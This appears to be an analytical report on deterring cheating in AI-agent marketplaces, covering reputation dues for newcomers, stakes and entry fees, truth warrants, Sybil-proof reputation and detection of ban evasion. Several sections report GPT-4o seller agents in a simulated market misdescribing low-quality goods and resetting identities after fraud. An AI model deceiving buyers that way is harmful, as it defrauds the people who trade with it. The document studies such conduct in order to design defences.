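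That seems to contradict Friedman and Resnick, who proved that adjusting dues to recent conduct hardly helps. The results probably differ because their model has a very large population in which defections never stop, whereas the simulation's standard settings have 100 peers, about one departure every hundred rounds and no random changes of strategy. Cheats can disappear from such a network as they learn that cheating is unprofitable, after which almost every stranger is honest and peers can safely trust them. An open agent network would probably attract new cheats all the time. The adaptive rule would then keep distrusting strangers, which would in effect impose dues on honest newcomers. A patient cheat could also wait until the rule was trusting strangers before exploiting it.

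### What people do when they can change names

All these models assume that established members know how badly to treat newcomers. In *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, Wibral (2014) used a laboratory experiment with 288 students at the University of Bonn to test whether people get this right.

Half the participants were buyers and half were sellers. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer with 10 units of money decided how much to send to a randomly assigned seller. The experimenter tripled the sum, the seller chose how much to send back, and the buyer rated the seller as good, neutral or bad. In one version, sellers kept their ratings throughout. In another, a seller could erase them before each round at no cost and appear as a new player. A third version had no ratings. Some participants joined in rounds 4, 8 and 13, so that a seller marked as new could be a real newcomer.

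| | Fixed ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sent by buyers, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average return | 61% | 36% | 16% |
| Average sent to sellers marked as new | 7.38 | 4.88 | – |

Free name changes reduced both trust and honesty, although the difference in the amounts buyers sent was only weakly significant. The benefit of erasable ratings over no ratings is less clear, because buyers did not send significantly more with them and the evidence that sellers behaved better is only suggestive.

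Sellers erased their ratings strategically. They did so in 28% of the rounds in which they could, most often when bad ratings outnumbered good ones by one. Such a seller could expect buyers to send 3.29, compared with 4.88 for a seller marked as new. After the first round, 90% of the sellers marked as new were old ones who had erased their ratings. Buyers lost 10% on average on these sellers but earned a 40% return from true newcomers.

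Buyers did impose dues, as the theory predicts, but the dues were too low. Under erasable ratings, sellers with more bad ratings than good earned 20.74 a round, while those with more good ratings earned 18.39. Under fixed ratings, the two groups earned about the same. Sellers marked as new behaved badly enough on average that buyers would have earned the most by sending them nothing, but this would also have shut out the honest tenth. Only buyers lost money from their leniency. Their earnings fell from 14.49 to 12.33 a round, while sellers as a group earned as much as before.

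Wibral repeated the comparison in a simpler game with 96 more participants, in which the seller either ships the goods or keeps the money. Buyers bought from 96% of sellers marked as new when ratings were fixed and from 52% when sellers could erase them. Sellers shipped 88% of the goods buyers had paid for when ratings were fixed and 69% when they could be erased.

Buyers in these experiments could not choose their sellers, and newcomers might do worse in a market where buyers can. But the evidence from real trade that Wibral cites does not suggest a very large penalty. In a field experiment on eBay, buyers paid 8% more for vintage postcards from a well-rated seller than for matching ones from accounts with little or no feedback. If a gap of that size permanently cut a new agent's income in proportion, a fresh identity in the running example would still be worth about 83, and a ban starts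 to deter only when that value falls to 28.5. The lower price would hurt a seller with thin profit margins more.

### Spare identities

In both Friedman and Resnick's game and Wibral's experiment, each player holds one name at a time, so a player who starts again earns only a newcomer's income until the dues are paid. An AI agent's operator can avoid this by paying the dues on other identities while the first is still trading. Neither study covers that case, so the effect on deterrence has to be inferred, but the running example gives an idea of its size.

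Suppose buyers trust an agent once its identity is eleven rounds old. An operator registers twelve identities at the start for 1 each and runs the agent under one of them. Like every other newcomer, the operator gives up about 62 during the first eleven rounds. After that, all twelve identities are old enough to be trusted. When the network bans the one in use, the operator switches the agent to the next and registers a replacement at the same price. The replacement becomes old enough before the operator runs out of trusted identities, even if the network imposes a ban in every round.

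For this operator, V_new equals V_old again, and the expected loss from cheating falls from 50.2 back to 0.8. The dues were meant to apply once per ban but now apply only once per operator. Honest newcomers still pay them in full, but the market loses most of the benefit.

This argument assumes that the spare identity would otherwise have been idle. If every established identity could earn 10 a round from customers of its own, the operator would already be using all twelve, and a ban on one would cut off its income until a replacement had served its dues. That may happen in a young market with more customers than agents can serve. It is less likely to last when operators can copy their agents at will, because there will then be too few customers to keep every identity busy.

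People can also keep spare accounts, and waiting is no more expensive for them than for an agent. Agents differ from people when the dues consist of work, because an operator can have copies of the agent do it. Suppose each new identity must complete one unpaid job in each of its first eleven rounds. If computing and materials cost 0.50 a job, an established spare costs 6.50, including registration. Deterrence requires a cost of 62.50, so each job would have to cost the operator about 5.60. An honest newcomer may be giving up a full income of 10 in each of those rounds, but that forgone income does not help deter an operator with idle spares. Only the cost of establishing each identity does.

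Such dues must also involve work that somebody checks. If a network judges newcomers' progress by ratings alone, an operator may be able to buy a record instead of earning it, as on ERC-8004. Few operators there seem to be letting empty tokens age, but this is weak evidence against the danger, since an aged token is worth little when so few established agents have a record worth imitating.

Dues paid in money don't have this weakness, because an operator with twelve identities must pay them for each one. A network could also make waiting costly by requiring each identity to lock up a deposit while it is registered, so that unused identities tie up money.

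## Can deposits make cheating and restarting unprofitable?

A network can charge a nonrefundable entry fee for each identity or require a stake, which is a deposit that it returns if the agent leaves in good standing and takes, or "slashes", if the agent cheats. Both make it expensive to start again after a ban, but an honest agent's operator loses the fee and gets the stake back.

### Fees and stakes in the running example

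In the running example, cheating brings in 50, the chance of a ban is 0.8, and the ban costs the operator only 1 if buyers treat a new identity like the old one. Now suppose each identity also needs a stake S. A banned operator loses S and pays 1 to register again. The new identity needs a stake too, but that money still belongs to the operator. Cheating doesn't pay when

0.8 × (S + 1) ≥ 50,

so the stake must be at least 61.5. At that level an operator who cheated in every round would earn an average of 10 + 50 − 0.8 × 62.5 = 10, the same as from honest trade.

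An entry fee of 61.5 deters just as well, because a banned operator has to pay it again. But honest newcomers also pay it, so a business worth 90 is worth only 27.5 to somebody setting it up, about what eleven rounds of dues would leave. Somebody does receive the fee, though, and the network could spend it on catching cheats. Friedman and Resnick concluded that entry fees let a community trust its newcomers but exclude some players with low payoffs. In a passage quoted in *Cheap Pseudonyms, Privacy, and Sex Offenders* (2007), they add that a charge may shut out poor people and those still finding out whether it is worth joining.

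| Chance of catching a cheat | Fee or stake needed | Value of starting an honest business, with the fee | Value with the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49 | 40 | 85 |
| 80% | 61.5 | 27.5 | 83 |
| 60% | 82 | 7 | 82 |
| 50% | 99 | −10 | 80 |

The last column assumes that locking up the stake costs the operator 1% of it per round, and that the discount factor of 0.9 reflects a one-in-ten chance each round that the business closes and gets the stake back. If 0.9 instead reflects the operator's impatience or borrowing rate, a stake locked up indefinitely without interest is effectively lost, and it costs an honest agent as much as the fee.

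The bottom row shows the main advantage of a stake, which is that it can exceed everything the agent expects to earn because it is refundable. At a 50% detection rate, no amount of dues deters cheating. A fee of 99 would, but it would also keep out every honest operator.

A stake also deters an operator who plans to leave the market, whom a ban does little to deter. Such an operator saves the price of a new identity, so the stake has to be 62.5 instead of 61.5, and the network must hold it long enough for victims to complain. In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026), which models blockchain networks that pay outside providers for a service, the stake stays locked for at least one period after the provider asks for it back. A provider that fails a check loses part or all of its stake and cannot work until it tops the stake up. Code imposes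 the penalty, so deterrence doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish. Exclusion plays a minor part in such a system because it serves to make the provider pay, and a provider that has paid may return at once under the same name.

Spare identities let an operator escape dues, but they help little against stakes. Twelve spares would tie up 738 in stakes, and the operator would still lose 61.5 each time the network banned one. A network could combine the two methods, since five rounds of dues would lower the necessary stake to about 25. But an operator with established spares would avoid the dues and face only the smaller stake.

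### When a good reputation makes theft more tempting

In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the gain from cheating grows with an agent's reputation. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's record. The reputation level, F, is how well clients rate the agent, and the maturity, M, is how much evidence supports that rating. These determine v(F, M), the amount of business that clients entrust to the agent in each period. An agent attracts little business if it has a perfect rating but almost no history, or a long history of bad work. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with the best possible record handles business worth 1 in each period.

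In each period the agent can work honestly or steal. Honest work earns a fee f on each unit of business. The agent also chooses how much effort to make, which costs money now but improves its future rating. If it steals, it takes a share θ of the business entrusted to it, pays a cost κ_R to get going again, and continues with a worse record. A network may require a stake equal to a fraction κ_S of the business. A thief loses the stake, and an honest agent pays a cost a on each unit of money locked up. With a discount factor β, the value of a record is that of the better option:

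**V(F, M) = the larger of**

- **theft: (θ − κ_S)v − κ_R + β × V(record after theft)**
- **honest work: (f − aκ_S)v − cost of effort + β × V(record after honest work)**

The second line assumes that the agent chooses the most profitable level of effort. V appears on both sides because a record is valuable partly for the records it can lead to. To solve the equation, the researchers started with V at zero everywhere, calculated the better option for each record, and put the results back into the equation. They repeated the last two steps until the values stopped changing. Every thief in the model is caught, so a real network that misses some thefts would need larger stakes than the model implies.

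Forcing an agent to restart from scratch after it steals deters theft more than leaving a bad rating on its existing identity. Suppose an agent with a perfect record steals but keeps its identity, and the latest feedback counts for 10% of its rating. F falls to 0.9, M stays at 1, and the agent keeps about 95% of its business. If it must restart with F and M both at 0.01, the researchers' baseline for a new identity, it keeps only 1%.

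That result requires the damaged record to be worth at least as much as a blank one. A blank record may be worth more if buyers trust newcomers, or if a good record is as cheap to fake as it is on ERC-8004. The thief would then drop the damaged name without a ban, so a ban would only force it to do what it would have done anyway.

When reputations change very slowly, it is easy to see whether a better record adds more to what an agent can steal now or to the future income it would lose. One extra unit of business adds θ to the proceeds of a theft. It adds f in every period to the income from honest work, which is worth f/(1 − β) today. Without a stake, temptation therefore rises with reputation when

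**θ > f/(1 − β).**

In the baseline example, a thief can take 70% of the business and an honest agent earns a fee of 6%. At a discount factor of 0.9, an endless stream of fees on one unit of business is worth 0.6, less than the 0.7 from theft. At 0.95, the stream is worth 1.2, which is more than the theft. A better reputation also makes the agent safer.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a restart cost of 0.05 and no stake, the formula for slow-moving reputations implies that theft is profitable only for agents with more than about 45% of the maximum business. A buyer who picked the agent with the longest and best record would therefore pick one that steals.

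### How large the stake has to be

Gatta and colleagues first compare the two options by their income in the current period alone. For an agent with a perfect record, theft and honest work pay equally well when the stake, as a share of the business, is

**[θ − f − κ_R/v(1,1)]/(1 − a).**

With a capital cost a of 3% per period and the baseline values above, this is (0.7 − 0.06 − 0.05)/0.97, or about 0.61. An agent entrusted with $1,000 would have to stake $608. If it stole, it would take $700, lose the $608 and spend $50 on restarting, leaving $42. If it worked honestly, it would earn a $60 fee, less $18 for the locked-up capital, which also leaves $42.

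This threshold covers only one period, so it doesn't settle the long-run choice. The honest agent keeps its record and continues to earn fees, while the thief has to rebuild. In the limiting case where reputations hardly change, a deposit of about 8% keeps even the best-rated agent honest at a discount factor of 0.9. But that assumes a restarted agent stays tiny forever, which is an extreme form of dues. If the thief could instead buy back a perfect record immediately for the restart cost of 0.05, both options would lead to the same future, and the one-period threshold of 61% would apply. In this example, cheap re-entry makes the necessary deposit nearly eight times as large, and honest agents have to post it too.

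The researchers also solved the full model for a grid of 300 by 300 possible records and measured the share for which theft was the better choice. That share was generally smaller when stakes were larger, when agents were more patient, and when a thief had to restart rather than keep a damaged identity. In a series with a discount factor of 0.9 and a capital cost of 3%, theft was the better choice for some records without a stake, but for none once the stake was large enough. The simple rule about temptation rising with reputation worked well when each period's feedback moved the record by 0.1%, but became less accurate as that weight rose towards 20%. The parameters are illustrative, so the model is more useful for showing which way a change shifts incentives than for setting a stake in a real market.

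### Staked claims in a market of language-model agents

In a second version of the market that Lei and colleagues simulated with GPT-4o, sellers could stake money on individual claims. A seller could attach an $8 "truth warrant" to the claim that an item was high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8. *Truth warrants*, a dissertation at Boston University, had tested the idea on people sharing news and found that it improved the quality of what they shared.

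A warrant protects the buyer of one item regardless of what name the seller uses, so a new identity doesn't help the seller when a challenge succeeds. A challenge turns the $6 profit on a falsely described item into a $2 loss, while an honest high-quality sale earns $4. If buyers challenge a share p of false warranted claims, cheating earns less on average than honesty when 6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4.

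| Average per run, over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality items sold as high-quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Share of sellers' profit from those items | 22.6% | 5.1% |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With warrants available, cheating fell by about two-thirds, and buyers and sellers were both better off because sellers produced more high-quality goods. The number of high-quality goods also stayed steady through the last rounds, when sellers had the least reputation left to protect.

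However, it seems that no seller ever lost a deposit. Lei and colleagues report a dishonest profit of $84, which is exactly what the fourteen false sales would earn at the full profit of $6 each. A single successful challenge would have reduced that total. Either the cheats attached no warrants to their false claims, or buyers didn't challenge them, or the reported profit leaves out the penalties.

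Buyers had so much money that they bought every item listed, whatever the seller's ratings, so sellers did not need to risk a warrant. Fraud without a warrant was still the most profitable move. Cheating therefore fell because of how GPT-4o reacted to reading the rules about warrants and penalties, even though those rules had not made honesty the best choice. Agents that calculated more carefully might have ignored them.

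The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate series with ratings only, sellers listed an average of 131.6 falsely described items per run, nearly three times as many as in the table. When the researchers let sellers talk to one another and posted messages about economic pressure in their channel, the average fell below ten even without warrants. Adding warrants reduced it to zero when the message was about rising platform fees and to 1.0 when it was about an urgent debt, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 when it was about a price war.

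### What sellers said about starting again, and what they did

The finding that 63.4% of sellers would reset their identity comes from the ratings-only market. The researchers interviewed all ten sellers in every round, which gave 100 answers per run, and kept the interviews out of the agents' memories so the questions would not affect later trading.

The wording of the question encouraged a reset. Sellers were told that fraud had ruined their record and that new buyers would be extremely hard to find. Even sellers who had traded honestly were told this, and no seller in this market had trouble finding buyers.

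Sellers used the real reset function 10.6 times per run, or in about 11% of their turns. The gap between 63% and 11% doesn't prove that sellers misreported their intentions, because most of the time a seller probably didn't have the ruined reputation that the question described. The function also wasn't available in every round, and the instructions allowed only one action per round, so a seller that reset its identity apparently couldn't list anything that round. Ratings affected neither prices nor sales, so a reset could not bring any profit. The resets therefore show that these agents will change identities when they can, but not that they can tell when doing so is profitable.

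Lei and colleagues did not ask the question in the market with warrants, so the experiment can't show whether stakes make agents less willing to start again. It also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model might be more honest, or it might identify fraud without a warrant as the best move and resetting as pointless.

### Staked claims with human buyers

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, report a related experiment in which 250 people bought products from automated sellers over about 5,000 rounds. They conclude that staked claims limited the sellers' deception. Mehta also worked on the GPT-4o study, so the two results don't come from independent teams.

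A working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes what may be the same experiment, with 250 buyers and 5,208 rounds. Its sellers followed scripts. One always sold low quality, one was always honest and warranted every claim, and others switched quality after a sale or near the end. Because the sellers were scripted, the experiment can't show whether a stake deters fraud, but it does show how people shop when only some sellers offer warrants.

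Each person chose among seven products in each of seven rounds. Half saw only ratings, and the other half also saw which claims had a warrant. Sellers could change their brand for free after every round, and the researchers intended rebranding to be the best move for any seller with more bad ratings than good. An honest seller made 4 on an ordinary sale and 6 on a warranted one, because warranted goods cost buyers 12 instead of 10. A cheating seller made 8 on an ordinary sale, and 2 on a warranted one after losing a challenge. As in the GPT-4o market, cheating without a warrant was the most profitable plan, as long as somebody bought the product.

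The human buyers made that plan less attractive. Where warrants were available, products without one sold an average of 0.19 fewer units than in the ratings-only market, and their sellers waited 1.5 rounds longer for a first sale. Having a warrant was associated with 0.31 more units sold and a first sale 3.3 rounds earlier. A warrant system needs this behaviour to deter re-entry. A banned cheat can get a new name for free, but if buyers avoid claims without a warrant, the cheat must either put money at risk or go without customers.

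Buyers still ended up worse off than in the ratings-only market. The researchers had priced warranted goods 20% higher without giving buyers more to spend, and total sales fell by 11.4%. The working paper also reports fewer false claims, but a note left in the draft says this comparison still needs statistical testing.

### Who decides that an agent cheated

In both experiments, a computer had access to the true quality of every item and settled each challenge correctly. Real networks need a way to judge quality. A program can check whether an agent met a deadline or returned a file, and automatically slash the stake if it didn't, but it can't easily detect a misleading legal summary or made-up market research.

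The necessary stake depends heavily on the chance of detecting cheating. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of autonomous agents, sets minimum stakes according to that chance for each kind of cheating. Its figures seem to be design assumptions rather than measurements. Any of its three checks would almost certainly expose an agent that substituted a different output. For work in the correct format but with the wrong meaning, the estimated chance of detection is practically zero if the network only compares digital fingerprints of the output, 33% to 67% if several agents repeat the job and a language model compares their answers, and 70% to 90% if a person reviews it.

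In the running example, the stake would need to be about 55 to 70 with human review, or 74 to 151 if checking is done by repeating the job. With fingerprints alone, no stake would be enough, because the network would never confiscate it. Human review also costs money for every job checked, which may be too expensive for small transactions.

A judge can also punish an honest agent by mistake. If that happens in 5% of rounds, honest agents sometimes lose their stakes too, and the deterrence condition becomes (0.8 − 0.05) × (S + 1) ≥ 50. The stake then has to rise to about 66, and an honest agent loses an average of 3.3 a round to mistaken penalties, a third of its income. The same mistakes would do much less damage if the only penalty were a ban that the agent could escape by paying 1. A network that relies on large stakes therefore needs a more accurate judge than one that relies on weak bans.

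Warrants also give buyers a reason to challenge true claims, because the buyer collects the forfeited money. Some of the human buyers did this, apparently hoping for a payout, but lost their challenge fee because the computer always ruled correctly. A judge who made mistakes could make such challenges profitable. With a fee of $1 and a warrant of $8, as in the GPT-4o market, challenging a true claim is profitable on average if the judge wrongly upholds more than one in eight of these challenges.

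### Small operators and large thefts

An honest operator eventually gets the stake back but has to raise the money first. The agent in the running example earns 10 a round, so a stake of 61.5 is more than six rounds of income. If locking up the money costs 1% a round, the agent gives up about 6% of its income. With the same stake, an agent that earned only 1 a round would give up more than 60%.

Gatta and colleagues set the stake in proportion to the business handled, which removes that disparity but not the difference in borrowing costs. With their fee of 6% and stake of 61%, honest work loses money once locking up capital costs more than about 10% per period. A large company might pay much less than that, but a hobbyist borrowing on a credit card might not. Where capital is expensive, a larger stake can even make theft more tempting for an agent with a strong reputation, although under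 the model's assumptions for slow-moving reputations it never turns an honest agent into a thief. Larger stakes also make honest agents work less hard, because each extra unit of business brings in less profit. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

They suggest that a network could reduce the burden by paying interest on stakes or by accepting an asset that has few other uses. They don't discuss a drawback of the second option, which is that losing the asset may not hurt much if the operator can do little else with it. Interest preserves the penalty and compensates the honest agent for waiting.

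A stake deters thefts only up to a certain size. The stake of 61.5 in the running example is right for a gain of 50, but if the agent could steal 500, the stake would have to be 624. An operator could steal 500 by accepting ten jobs at once, backing them all with the same deposit, and stealing 50 on each. Warrants handle this better than a single deposit per identity because each claim has its own money behind it.

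Some gains from cheating never appear in a network's accounts. An agent hired for $20 to tidy a company's files might copy a customer list worth thousands. A stake based on the price of the job would be far too small, and the network may not know what the agent could see. Gatta and colleagues mention ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard that holds a client's payment in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. This stops the agent from taking the $20 and doing nothing, but it doesn't protect the customer list.

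The network could limit each agent to jobs in which it could steal no more than its deposit. An honest newcomer with little capital could then take only small jobs until it had saved enough for a larger deposit. This restriction would in effect be another form of dues for newcomers.

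## Can a network recognise a banned operator who returns?

A stake deters cheating even if the network never links an identity to its operator. If the network could recognise a banned operator and refuse every new identity they created, a ban alone would deprive the operator in the running example of the full 90 that the old identity was worth. But a network receives only the messages that agents send, and one machine can send them under any number of names.

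### Why strangers can't prove they are distinct

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked what the members of a network can learn about one another without a trusted authority. In the model, machines communicate over a channel that delivers every message to everybody. A cryptographic key can show that two messages came from the same holder, but messages with different keys may also come from one holder. The model favours defenders because nobody can block or overload the channel, so its negative results should also apply to real networks.

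Without an authority, members can test a newcomer themselves or rely on other members to vouch for it. To show they are distinct, two identities must do something together that one party could not do alone. Douceur describes three such tests. Members can demand replies within a short time, ask each identity to store a large block of unique data and return randomly chosen excerpts, or set each one a computing puzzle. In the puzzle, an identity searches by trial and error for an input that a scrambling function turns into an output ending in a set number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the average work, but checking the answer still takes a single step.

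An operator with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass a resource test as ρ members. If a hobbyist's laptop has to be able to pass, a company with the power of 1,000 laptops can hold 1,000 identities. Members must also test all identities at the same moment. Otherwise the operator can reuse one machine to pass under any number of names in turn. Storage tests are a partial exception, because members can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data. The operator must then keep storage set aside for every spare identity, much like money locked in a deposit, but the test also takes up most of an honest member's storage.

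Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a newcomer needs three vouchers. An operator with the resources of four minimal machines can create three identities that pass the test directly, and those three can vouch for as many others as the operator likes. If 900 honest members test newcomers at different times, an operator with only one minimal machine can present a different identity to each group of three and get 300 identities accepted.

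Douceur concludes that such tests work only if all members have nearly identical resources, the whole network tests everyone at once, and the number of members who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number who are dishonest. No large network can realistically meet these conditions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later examined 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification by a trusted party or offered no solution.

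Some networks depend on an unacknowledged authority. A system that identifies machines by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate the addresses. Moltbook similarly relied on X when it asked owners to claim their agents from an X account.

Even under ideal conditions, these tests would not stop a banned operator who needs only one identity at a time. The operator can shift resources from the banned identity to its replacement, so the test deters a return only by what it costs to pass. In the running example, a puzzle would have to consume $62.50 of computing to deter cheating. Honest newcomers would have to spend the same amount, and unlike an entry fee, it would benefit nobody in the network.

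### Counting links instead of identities

SybilGuard, a protocol from 2006, uses a graph of trust between the people behind the identities. An operator can create a million identities and link them to one another, but a link to an honest person needs that person's agreement, so only a few links connect the false identities to the rest of the network. To check a newcomer, a member follows random paths through the graph from their own position and the newcomer's, and accepts the newcomer if the paths cross. Paths from honest members spread widely and usually cross, but most paths that start among the false identities stay among them.

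Later protocols lowered the limit. One allowed ten to thirty false votes for each link to an honest person in a network of a million users, and another reduced this to about one.

A banned operator needs only one new identity to return. If that identity has a single link to an honest member, it doesn't form a suspicious cluster, and an honest newcomer may have a single link too. The network can do better if it penalises the link as well as the identity. The protocol that allows one false vote per link also reduces the influence of participants who repeatedly vote maliciously. If a network did something similar after a ban, whoever vouched for the operator would have less power to vouch again, and the operator would have to find a new sponsor each time. Members might then become reluctant to sponsor honest strangers.

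The method also assumes that honest members form one well-connected group. A small honest community whose members mostly know one another also has few links to the outside, so the method can mistake it for a group of false identities. The limit is useful only if links to honest members are hard to get. People form friendships slowly, but an operator could have copies of an agent do small jobs for hundreds of customers and collect a link from each. On ERC-8004, agents rarely rate one another, so the method would have very few links to analyse.

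### Reputation that extra identities cannot raise

A network can also let agents create many identities but calculate reputation in a way that makes the extra ones useless. Such a calculation is called Sybil-proof. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) represents trust as a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that A trusts B. A reputation function is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of arrows and ignores who the agents are. The paper proves that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof.

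A small example shows why. Agents A and B have traded with a seller W and trust it. V has just registered, perhaps after a ban, and nobody trusts it yet:

A → W ← B        V

V's operator now registers two more identities, A′ and B′, and has both declare their trust in V:

A → W ← B        A′ → V ← B′

The two halves are identical except for the names, so a symmetric function must give V and W the same score. PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, is symmetric. In a simplified version, each agent gets 0.15 plus 85% of the combined scores of the agents that trust only it. W scores 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.405, and V's two false supporters raise its score from 0.15 to the same 0.405. A third would raise it to 0.53, ahead of W. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is safe even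 if the attacker can add only one identity.

The alternative is to calculate reputation from one observer's position. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls this a necessary condition for Sybil-proofness. One such method, max-flow, treats trust as the capacity of a pipe and scores an agent by how much could flow to it from the observer. If a buyer O trusts A and B at 5 each, and each of them trusts W at 5, then W scores 10. Another agent, V, scores zero however many false supporters it has, because no pipe leads from O to V or to any of them.

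If O later trusts V at 1, V scores 1, and each false identity that V vouches for can score up to 1. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that an operator can benefit from their combined score. If a score of 1 is enough to obtain a favour, 100 identities can obtain 100 favours from one honest job. Stannat and colleagues call an attack strongly beneficial when its profit can grow without limit relative to the honest work invested, and max-flow does not prevent such attacks.

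Stannat and colleagues write that max-flow stops an agent from improving its rank, while Loiseau's slides list it as vulnerable. A simple case supports Loiseau if agents may change whom they trust. Suppose the observer O trusts V at 5 and W at 1, and V trusts W at 5. W scores 6 and V scores 5. If V withdraws its trust in W, W drops to 1 and V moves ahead. PathRank avoids this problem by ranking agents by their single best chain of trust from the observer. Any agent whose best chain runs through V already ranks below V, so V gains nothing by breaking the chain.

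These methods penalise re-entry, because a banned agent's new identity starts with no trust from anyone. But they don't recognise the returning operator. An honest newcomer also starts with no trust, so the penalty is another form of dues.

Bans do weaken spare identities that get their reputation from the banned agent. Suppose an agent with a good reputation vouches for eleven spares. When the network bans the agent and deletes its links, the spares lose all the reputation that flowed through it. To stay trusted after the ban, a spare needs its own trust from honest agents, and the operator has to earn that separately for each spare.

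### AgentRank-UC

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking for AI agents, AgentRank-UC, that combines how often others use an agent with how well it performs. After each period, agents send the marketplace signed totals of the jobs they gave to others, the success rate, and the quality, speed, cost and risk. The marketplace calculates a usage score x and a competence score y for each agent, both by a method similar to PageRank. The final rank is proportional to

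**x^p × y^(1 − p),**

where p sets the weight of usage. Every agent also receives a small guaranteed share of both scores, so newcomers remain visible.

To test resistance to Sybils, the researchers simulated a group of five to ten mediocre agents that mostly called one another. The table averages the results over three types of task.

| Ranking method | Share of total rank held by the Sybil group | True competence of the top ten other agents |
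|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 16% | 0.80 |
| AgentRank-UC | 12% | 0.83 |
| Competence only | 8% | 0.84 |
| Simple success rate | 7% | 0.88 |

AgentRank-UC gave the group of Sybils less prominence than a ranking by usage did, but the two methods that ignored usage gave it even less. The test was easy for those two methods because the Sybils inflated only the number of calls. The simulation drew each job's outcome from the agent's real ability, but a dishonest operator could have its identities report every job they did for one another as a success. The proposed protocol would randomly audit 1% to 5% of reporting relationships, but this experiment contained no false outcomes for an audit to find.

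The paper also proves an upper limit on the Sybils' share of total rank, but the limit is loose. Suppose 10 of 100 agents are Sybils, they hold 10% of total competence, and usage and competence count equally. With PageRank's usual setting of 0.85, the limit is 89%. If every identity gets the same guaranteed share, an operator can also gain rank by registering more identities. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving verified agents a larger share, but someone would have to verify them.

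To limit re-entry, they propose that new identities start with little influence and gain it over several periods, unless a stake or technical verification supports them. This slow start is again a form of dues, and the simulations don't test it. In a separate experiment, a highly competent newcomer rose in the ranking as its results accumulated. A banned agent that returned with its skills intact could rise in the same way.

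### Recognising evaders by their behaviour

Even if a graph reveals nothing about a lone new account, the account may still behave like the one it replaces. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, looked for such similarities on Wikipedia. Among accounts that moderators had attributed to the same user, they found 8,551 pairs in which the user opened the second account after a ban on the first. Half of the second accounts appeared within about five days of the ban.

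The two accounts in a pair resembled each other. On a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets, the pages they edited overlapped by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.0001 when the researchers matched the banned account with an unrelated malicious one. Their vocabulary overlapped by 0.118, compared with 0.046 for the unrelated match. The second account lasted a median of three and a half days, compared with 18 for the first, but in 32% of pairs it lasted longer than the first.

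The researchers trained a simple statistical model on three tasks. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | AUC |
|---|---|
| Predict which banned users will return | 0.78 |
| Tell a returning user from a harmless one after three edits | 0.85 |
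| Tell a returning user from other malicious ones at the time of the second ban | 0.90 |

In another test, the model had to pick a returning user's earlier account from about 50 candidates. The correct account was among its top five choices 99.2% of the time and was usually its first choice.

This last result is less useful for enforcing bans than it looks, because the true match was always among the candidates. The test shows that the model can identify which banned user has returned once somebody knows that one has. A network first has to find out whether a newcomer is a returning banned user, and it may have thousands of banned accounts to compare. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a false match, comparing an honest newcomer with 50 banned accounts would produce at least one false match about 40% of the time.

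The data also leave out everyone who evaded a ban without getting caught. There could be many of them, since Niverthi and colleagues cite a figure from Reddit that its moderators identify only 10% of evaders. The moderators who identified the pairs may have relied on some of the same clues as the model, in which case its accuracy partly reflects agreement with them.

### How accurate recognition would have to be

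An AUC doesn't correspond to a single error rate, because moderators can make the alarm more or less sensitive. As a rough guide, suppose the model's scores for evaders and for honest newcomers form two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.85, an alarm that catches half the evaders will also flag about 7% of honest newcomers. If 100 of every 10,000 newcomers are evaders, it flags 50 evaders and about 680 honest newcomers, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

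Deterring banned operators from returning requires a much more sensitive detector. In the running example, a new identity costs 1. Suppose the network recognises a banned operator with probability d at each registration and rejects the identity immediately, and the operator tries again after each rejection. The operator then needs 1/(1 − d) attempts on average, so returning costs an average of 1/(1 − d). To raise that cost to the 62.5 needed for deterrence, d must be 98.4%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the early Wikipedia detector could catch that share of evaders only by also flagging about three-quarters of honest newcomers.

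Charging for registration lowers the share of returning operators that the network must recognise. If every attempt cost 10, recognising 84% would be enough, because the operator would pay again after each rejection. Recognising an operator long after it registers a new identity deters less, because the operator collects income until then.

Niverthi and colleagues warn moderators not to punish anyone on suspicion of evasion alone. They recommend using tools that detect evasion only in egregious cases and as a supplement to human judgement, partly because strict automated screening can drive newcomers away.

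### Why honest agents can look alike

Ban evaders on Wikipedia were easier to recognise because people find it hard to change their habits. Niverthi and colleagues excluded usernames from their detection model because they are easy to change, but kept writing style because disguising it takes more mental effort. The operator of an AI agent can avoid most of that effort by rewriting the agent's instructions or switching models.

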